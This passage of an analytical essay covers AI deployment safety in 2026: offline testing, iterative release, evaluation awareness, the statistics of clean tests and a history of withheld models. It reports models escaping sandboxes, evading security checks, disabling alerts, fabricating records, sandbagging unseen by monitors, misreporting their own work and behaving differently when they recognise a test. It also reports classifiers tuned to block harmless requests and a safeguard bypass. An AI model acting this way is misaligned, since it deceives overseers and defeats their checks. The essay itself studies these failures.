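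### The reply from October 2026

The obvious objection is that Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted live internet access that month despite being rivals. If the simplest version of the sceptical view were right, each would have waited for the other, or stayed connected to gain an advantage.

A sceptic can answer that *L* had gone up. After the summer's break-ins, both companies could expect another one to cost them more. OpenAI had also learned more about how likely another one was, because it had set swarms of agents to try to escape from its sandboxes, and they exposed a series of weaknesses. Such events give a company good reason to raise its estimate of *L*, even if no court or regulator has acted. Biderman's prediction holds only if an accident and the reaction to it count as being "forced".

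Isolation may also have become easier than the sceptics expected. OpenAI closed its network with software and an offline web copy, and didn't have to move its researchers into the data centres. In the invented example, suppose that with a good offline copy, a company that isolates alone gets 3 instead of 1, and its connected rival gets 6 − *L* instead of 8 − *L*. Connecting then stops being the better choice once *L* reaches 2, instead of 4. A better offline copy can therefore have some of the same effect as a law, and a company that shared one with its rivals would make it easier for them to isolate too.

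The October restrictions also left out the most expensive parts of isolation. They covered training and internal evaluations, where a company can use stored web pages instead of live ones. Competition for customers is strongest in products, and neither company took its products offline. OpenAI acknowledged in November that its safety requirements slow its releases, so it is accepting some delay, at least for now.

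OpenAI said it would keep frontier training offline only until its safeguards justified broader internet access, Engadget reports, and OpenAI itself will judge when that is. If one company reconnects first and its agents improve noticeably as a result, the other will have to decide whether to stay offline alone.

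## The case that a closed test before release is not enough

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their testing offline permanently, a closed test before release could still fail to protect people. The test might be too unlike the real world to show how the model will behave there. It might also come too late, since company staff use models before release.

### Release as a way to learn

OpenAI argues that a developer learns how to make AI safe partly by releasing it. Under what it calls "iterative deployment", the company releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. Gradual release is also supposed to give society time to adapt.

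OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases its case for deployment on a view of how AI will develop. If powerful AI arrived in one sudden jump, developers could only rehearse for that moment and would have to treat today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it did this when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, with developers able to learn something from each about the next. In that case, it writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

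A good argument against relying on closed tests is that they contain only the situations their designers thought of, while millions of users will come up with many others.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, disputes the company's account of its history. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the GPT-2 launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. If he is right, a company can hold a model back at first and still learn from releasing it gradually.

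The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, raises a more basic objection in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which says that OpenAI's plan relies on unproven assumptions and that the company should take responsibility for proving them. Learning by release does assume that each model's mistakes will be small enough to recover from and similar enough to the next model's to be instructive, and nobody can guarantee either. OpenAI partly concedes the second point, calling insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for future ones.

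The doctrine also has an exception for very dangerous models. OpenAI says that if the risks became unacceptable even relative to the benefits, it would probably test the model in "secure, controlled settings". It might then limit the model to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself. OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* likewise said that the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. OpenAI's case for gradual release is therefore compatible with closed tests, which the company reserves for later, more dangerous systems.

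### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because of a fault its tests had missed. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer and fairly frank account.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of fresher data and of the model's memory of past conversations. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

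Before launch, OpenAI tested the model on stored sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, and asked its own experts to talk to the model. Finally, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

The stored tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. No test before launch specifically measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable numbers, and it launched the update.

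The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. They complained that the model had become fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI found that the model was also validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday the 27th. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

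OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and changed how it approves updates. Behavioral problems such as deception or unreliability can now block a launch even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

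This episode is mixed evidence for gradual release. Wide use exposed the fault within days, and OpenAI could withdraw the update because the model ran on its own computers. But the small trial with real users had also been misleading, and the people who noticed something wrong before release were testers inside the company. A closed test that measured sycophancy might well have caught the problem.

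The kind of harm a company is learning from also matters. OpenAI distinguishes subtle problems such as changes in tone, where it says real-world use helps, from severe risks, which it tries to test for in advance. A company can remove a flattering chatbot in a day, though it can't undo a bad decision someone made on its advice. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, withdrawing the model will do little to repair the damage.

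### Testing against the real internet

Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, wants more realistic testing before release. In August 2026 he and others suggested that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. He told Insurance Journal that to measure what a model can do, evaluators have to get it "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario".

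The argument is strongest for hacking. In a closed test, the model attacks a target that the evaluators built, which may be simpler than a real company's network or just different from one. If the model does badly only because the test is artificial, its developer will underestimate it and perhaps release it with weak safeguards.

Irregular is an awkward advocate for this after its own configuration mistakes. Models from at least three firms had reached real victims by then, and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, warned that there may be other, unknown victims. Lahav is asking for controlled access, but the summer's accidents showed that the companies could not yet control that access reliably.

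Lahav's case is also narrower than OpenAI's. He mostly wants to know what a model *can* do, and testers can measure that on a faithful copy of a company's network, ideally one the company has agreed to provide. A test on the live internet could affect people who haven't agreed to take part. It is harder to find out offline what a model *tends* to do when it thinks its actions are real.

### When a model recognises the test

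Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Such a model might avoid a forbidden shortcut in a test but take it in real use. Similarly, drivers may slow down when they see a police car, so someone who only watches drivers near police cars will get a poor idea of how fast people drive.

The clues that a model is being tested are often mundane. Simulated tools may give contradictory replies, the data may look invented, or an obstacle may seem designed to provoke a particular response. According to OpenAI's account in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), more capable models notice these clues more easily, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

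Researchers can count how often a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, mentions being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that this rate had risen from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. A follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), says that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

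The trend continued in 2026. In the May system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document that reports the model's test results, Anthropic described hints of evaluation awareness that seemed to have only modest effects on behavior. In June, Anthropic reported "significant" rates for Mythos 5 and noted that the model did not always put its awareness into words. Counts based on a model's written reasoning therefore miss some cases.

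Anthropic therefore also uses interpretability tools to try to read the model's internal states. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, these tools linked a sense of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out a serious gap in these figures, which don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

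Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the version of the same model with stricter safeguards, also voiced suspicion that they were being tested, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in the real world harder to predict. Some of the improvement may be real, and some may have occurred because the model recognized that it was being tested.

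A small outside experiment suggests that the second possibility deserves attention. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When the researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The researcher tested only one environment, spent a couple of days on the work, and calls it very tentative.

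The problem extends beyond two American companies. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the testing group Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect safety tests.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. The OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models heeded warnings in a test and in similar real programming sessions. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

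Hsu and Arnesen think that the models often misidentified the test's purpose. When a model inferred that it should respect the warning, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it took the warning for a trick planted by an attacker to mislead it, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time. The test and real cases matched only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a model always behaves better when it recognises a test. An evaluator who knows that a model recognised the test doesn't yet know whether to adjust its score up or down.

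A model that deliberately underperformed in tests would be more worrying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do badly on purpose in evaluations without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result shows only that Astra can do this. Still, monitoring a model's reasoning gives less assurance once the model can keep incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning.

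### What a clean test can prove

Even a perfectly realistic test is weaker evidence about rare failures than people tend to assume. If a model fails independently on each run with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a system fails at a rate of *p* per run, the chance of 1,000 runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate consistent with a clean test at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95 per cent of such tests would have produced a failure. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation: after *n* clean runs, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

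| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 in 100 | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 3 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 | about 300 |
| 3 million | about 1 in a million | about 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But a model that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a failure, and it would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, a developer would need 3 million runs without a failure, which is a lot if each run is an agent's task lasting several hours.

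After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. In its launch announcement, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did this 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. An improvement that large is very unlikely to be luck in a test of any reasonable size. But Astra could still fail occasionally. Even if it had passed 100 cases without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

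The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Evaluators often repeat the same scenarios, so 1,000 runs might be ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. If a model always did the same thing on a given task, the evaluators would have only 100 independent results, and the limit would go back up to 3 in 100.

Most importantly, the test has to resemble real use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it passes 1,000 runs but recognises 800 of them. Only the other 200 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate there is about 1.5 per cent, or 15,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognises all 1,000 runs, the clean result puts no limit on that rate, and adding more runs that it recognises would not help.

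A rarer problem is a model that misbehaves only under specific conditions. AI Frontiers describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately created "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests but misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared. Ordinary sampling won't find such a fault if the test never includes the trigger.

### Harm before release

Better tests would not help much if they came after the harm. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) makes this argument by comparing AI models with cars. A crash test protects people who will buy the car, so the maker only needs to run it before the car goes on sale, but a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it while it is still inside the company.

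METR names three ways a model could cause harm before release. A thief could steal the model and use it without any safeguards. An employee could secretly misuse it. Or the model itself could pursue a goal that nobody intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company. This last danger can arise even during training.

Even if a company shuts a model down, the model's weights still exist and could be stolen. METR therefore wants companies to secure the weights of their current models before they develop more powerful ones.

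METR considers testing before release probably necessary, but not sufficient. At a minimum, it wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before *widespread internal use*. It also asks them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, monitor internal use, and publish how they manage the risks of models the public hasn't seen. It compares AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society expects strong security long before anyone has a product.

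Internal models matter more as companies use them to do AI research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites METR's estimate that models make AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, and notes that the company's internal model is ahead of the one it released. AI Frontiers adds that a faulty model with access to the training system could pass on subtle biases to its successors. The company might then test and release a model with biases inherited from an earlier one.

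In early 2025 much of this was a forecast. OpenAI gave a concrete example in July 2026, when it described pausing staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying.

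In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to report its results only on Slack. The model got around the sandbox and posted them on a public code-sharing site, following the instructions of the public contest it was working on. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and evaded a security check that had blocked its first attempt.

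OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behavior. Many safety controls judge one action at a time, so they can miss a long-running model taking a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to something its user would not have approved. The model could also learn what the checks missed and work around them.

After pausing access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It added a monitor that reviews the whole task and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several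 weeks.

OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment, and in part it was. Because it had given the model to few people and watched them closely, it found the problem before expanding access. But the post on the public site came from an evaluation, and the results got out because the sandbox failed. That month's much more serious attack on Hugging Face also began in an evaluation. It is sensible to start with limited internal use, but that doesn't replace a well-sealed test.

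Internal use can also weaken the systems meant to catch mistakes. In another case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. According to Infobae, OpenAI's automated auditors have also found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and fabricating records without telling the user. A company that waits until release to look for such behavior has already exposed its own systems to it.

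### Narrowing the gaps

Offline copies of websites partly address the complaint that closed tests are unrealistic, since a model can still browse and use applications in them. Evaluators can also add a trap to a page and run the identical test on the next model, which they can't do reliably on the live web.

Records of real use can improve the copy further. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran it through a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's programming work. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Such a simulation is probably a better guide to ordinary use than invented puzzles, but it reflects the work of OpenAI's staff, not what hospitals or criminals might do with the model. Models can also notice when simulated tools behave inconsistently, even if the conversation around them is real.

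Testing an offline copy will not show how millions of people react to a model over several weeks. Gradual release is useful for that, and it works best after closed testing for failures that would be too harmful to discover in public. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) takes roughly this approach, combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and automated auditors that search for failures.

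A more direct remedy for the timing problem is to test before internal use as well. After the July attack, OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, and restricted access for a period before making the model more widely available to staff as a coding agent. If other developers did the same, they would meet METR's minimum request. The restricted period is needed too, because OpenAI's tests at the time missed the long-running model's failures.

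Testing before internal use doesn't cover training, when a model may misbehave before there is a finished version to test. During training, companies have to rely on isolation and monitoring. Outsiders are starting to check how well this works at OpenAI, which signed agreements in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their initial assessments cover models during training and internal use. Apollo is to have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use and whether OpenAI would detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's alignment tests capture behavior such as deception.

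Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redactions limit its conclusions.

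## How companies have held back and released powerful models since 2019

Outside assessors may learn how well OpenAI tests its models, but even a good test protects nobody if the company releases the model whatever the result. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that the major labs already test before release, and would be insane not to, but he doubts that the results affect what they release. One way to find out is to look for models that a company finished, considered dangerous and kept from the public although no law required it. There have been several since 2019, though the companies often had mixed reasons.

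### GPT-2's four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training. At first it released only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

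*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of the episode. The company worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email and fill social media with automated abuse. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped that releasing a small version first would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models.

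Between the stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI monitored online communities with a record of spreading disinformation. Some members discussed misusing the model but didn't seem to have the skill. OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access. A Cornell University team asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

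OpenAI reported that it had found minimal evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues add that the company had learned more about the model's benefits, and that working with partners had made it more confident about publishing the two largest versions.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others. Two days after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, both Brown University graduates, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy that took about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI withheld its full model for another two and a half months, although anyone could download a rough equivalent.

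It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm, because little harm followed the full release. Critics at the time accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. But OpenAI could not take back a version once it had published it, so it made sense to watch what people did with a weaker one first. OpenAI also lost no sales by waiting, because it had no product to sell.

A staged release is less useful if the model leaks early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Serious research into a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

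### GPT-3, GPT-4 and the plug-ins

OpenAI stopped publishing its best models in June 2020, starting with GPT-3. Customers sent text over the internet to a model that stayed on OpenAI's computers, so the company could cut off anyone who misused it. New customers had to join a waiting list until November 2021. OpenAI also reviewed customers' apps before they went live.

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of releasing the model. Sales would pay for research, most outsiders could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse. Only the last reason is about safety, and the first would have been sufficient. GPT-3 is therefore a poor example of a company giving something up for safety, although OpenAI did gain control over how the model was used.

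GPT-4 is a better precedent. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, then spent more than six months testing and adjusting it, with help from over 50 outside experts, before announcing it on 14 March 2023. But in February, during the last weeks of that testing, Microsoft gave the public access to a version of GPT-4 through its Bing search engine, where it threatened and insulted some users.

Nine days after announcing GPT-4, OpenAI introduced plug-ins that connected ChatGPT to the web and to other companies' services. Its testers had found that plug-ins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or get round the model's restrictions. OpenAI began with a small group of users and limited the browsing tool to reading pages. This release was also staged, but it moved much faster than GPT-4's, which had followed half a year of work on what the model might write.

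### Less time for outside testers

Some later tests have been much shorter than six months. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, although outside red-teamers had worked with earlier versions for months. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers were getting only days with OpenAI's newest models. In July 2026 Chris Canal told Axios that testing time had fallen from five weeks to as little as five days.

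These figures aren't strictly comparable over time because they come from different people doing different kinds of tests, and Canal's figure is one evaluator's account. Companies also release models more often than in 2023, and a small update may not need as long a test as GPT-4 did.

Models have become harder to test. If an agent's task takes ten hours, an evaluator can fit only 12 runs, one after another, into five days. To complete 3,000 runs without a failure in that time, enough to rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000, the evaluator would have to run 250 copies around the clock. Few outside groups have that much access.

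Some outsiders have had more time since the summer. METR worked inside Anthropic for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But METR was studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Claude Mythos and the Fable suspension

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company considered it too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could use the model for defence. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day of the announcement.

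Anthropic chose these organisations itself, as developers normally do. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board". Testers chosen by the developer may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results, and a board would remove that worry.

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic ended the delay on 9 June by releasing two versions of a new model. A small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and the public got Claude Fable 5.

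The main difference was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch. The company also set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, so that a user who found a small gap would usually reach only something harmless. This annoyed customers, but Anthropic accepted a worse product so that it could sell it widely.

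Fable 5 was available for three days. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals from using them. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it shut both models off for everyone.

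The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad or universal bypass. Anthropic repeated the work and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

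Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

If Anthropic's findings are right, the order kept a product from everyone for 19 days over something competing models could already do. The government didn't know this on 12 June, and it had some reason to be cautious about a model that shared its underlying system with Mythos. But the order was legally binding, so this case isn't evidence that companies hold models back by choice.

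### Two versions of Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a test result. The company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access.

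On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It found two such flaws during one of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and two days later it began giving customers access.

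The whole sequence took less than four weeks. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but neither post gives the original planned date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

OpenAI did hold back Astra's most dangerous capability, advanced hacking. Only a small group of testers could use it at first, with other defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The version for everyone else refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added filters outside the model and monitors that stop it when it seems to be doing something unauthorised.

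The clearest case of a company cancelling a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks alone. But in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says it did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, sometimes misreporting what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

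Jain told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models instead. This was a change from April 2025, when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. It also answers thezvi's complaint in this one case, because a test stopped the launch.

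OpenAI went further with the unnamed model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the company deactivated it.

### Autumn releases and a new pause

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access to it at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). A company may restrict access for safety, to run an ordinary trial or to ration computing, so the restriction is weak evidence of caution unless the company's reasons are known. Whatever the reason, Google didn't slow down for long. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Anthropic's calls for a slowdown, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

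Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Three weeks later Amodei disclosed that the company had paused the general release of newer frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse "were not yet at the standard" that stronger models needed. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

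Some coverage merged this pause with a separate decision to delay training the next model by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two. The training delay is expected to end in January, while the pause on releases lasts until Anthropic is satisfied with its classifiers.

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many staff no longer believe these models can be released safely, even after a delay. One proposal is to keep frontier models inside the companies permanently and sell only narrower products based on them.

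Withholding a model from customers would protect the public from their misuse of it, but the dangers of internal use would remain. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Nor is withholding necessarily a sacrifice, since a company that uses its best model for its own research while selling a weaker one may gain an advantage over rivals.

### The cases side by side

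| Model | What the company withheld | From whom | For how long | Stated reason | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | The three larger versions | Everyone except research partners | Three to nine months | Fake news, impersonation, automated abuse | OpenAI saw little misuse |
| GPT-3 (2020) | The weights, and open sign-up | The public | Waiting list for 17 months; OpenAI never published the weights | Revenue, running costs, misuse | OpenAI opened sign-up after adding safeguards |
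| GPT-4 (2023) | The model | The public, though Bing users had it earlier | More than six months | Safety testing | OpenAI judged it ready |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | General access | Everyone except selected organisations | About four months, by Amodei's account | Hacking ability | Anthropic released Fable 5, with stronger safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | The model | All users | 19 days | A US export-control order | The government lifted the order |
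| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | The model, then its advanced hacking ability | The public, then everyone except a few testers | Some weeks for the model, longer for advanced hacking | Critical hacking ability | OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | The model | The public | Indefinitely | Deception and unauthorised actions | OpenAI turned to later models |
| Newer Anthropic models (2026) | General release | The public, and some staff use of one model | Still in force on 30 November | Inadequate misuse classifiers | Anthropic will decide |

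Companies do hold models back without a legal order, and they did so more often in 2026. But in nearly every voluntary case, the company itself chose the standard, ran the deciding tests and announced that the model had passed. Most of the delays were shorter than GPT-2's, although the models were far more dangerous.

### What open-weight rivals change

Holding a model back prevents misuse only until people can get something equally capable elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts Chinese models, which include many of the best open-weight ones, six to 12 months behind.

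Anthropic began holding Mythos back in February. Counting from then, Epoch's figure implies that an open-weight model roughly as capable would have arrived around June, so Anthropic's four months of restraint would have used up the whole lead. Amodei's figure implies an arrival between August 2026 and February 2027. In either case, defenders have a limited time to find and repair flaws before attackers can download an equivalent model, and one company can't extend that time by holding its own model back for longer.

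These estimates are rough. A model can be four months behind on general tests and further behind at hacking. Withholding a model may also lengthen the gap, since developers often train their own models on a stronger one's answers and can't do this without access to it.

The Fable 5 episode shows that the order withheld little of value to an attacker. Amazon's finding was easy to reproduce. The models that reproduced it included Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic says the finding didn't involve any of the hacking abilities unique to Mythos, so Kimi's result doesn't show that open-weight models had caught up with Mythos.

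Open-weight rivals also matter much less when the danger comes from the model itself. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have put more unreliable agents to work in people's accounts, no matter how many similar models were already available.

### Safety, cost or marketing

A company might hold a model back because it is dangerous, because it is expensive to run, or because a frightening model attracts attention and investment. All three reasons can apply in part to the same decision.

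Cost clearly limits access at times. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use of Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026. When Fable 5 came back in July, Anthropic let most subscribers spend only half their weekly allowance on it for the first week, then charged for it separately. Neither company described these limits as safety measures, which is mild evidence against the idea that they present every shortage as caution.

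Tech Trenches, a blog by a software engineer who has followed the industry's warnings since GPT-2, makes the most energetic case for the marketing explanation. It points out that Anthropic disclosed its training delay to investors as a risk in October, listed on the stock market on 19 November, and presented the same delay as safety leadership 11 days later. The shares rose about 7 per cent that morning. The company's money-making products still came out on schedule, and nobody outside the company could check the original plan.

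The last point is strong, but the timing is weaker evidence. Anthropic releases models so often that almost any announcement will fall near a release, and the author admits he can't prove anyone planned it. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so some of the rise probably had nothing to do with the essay.

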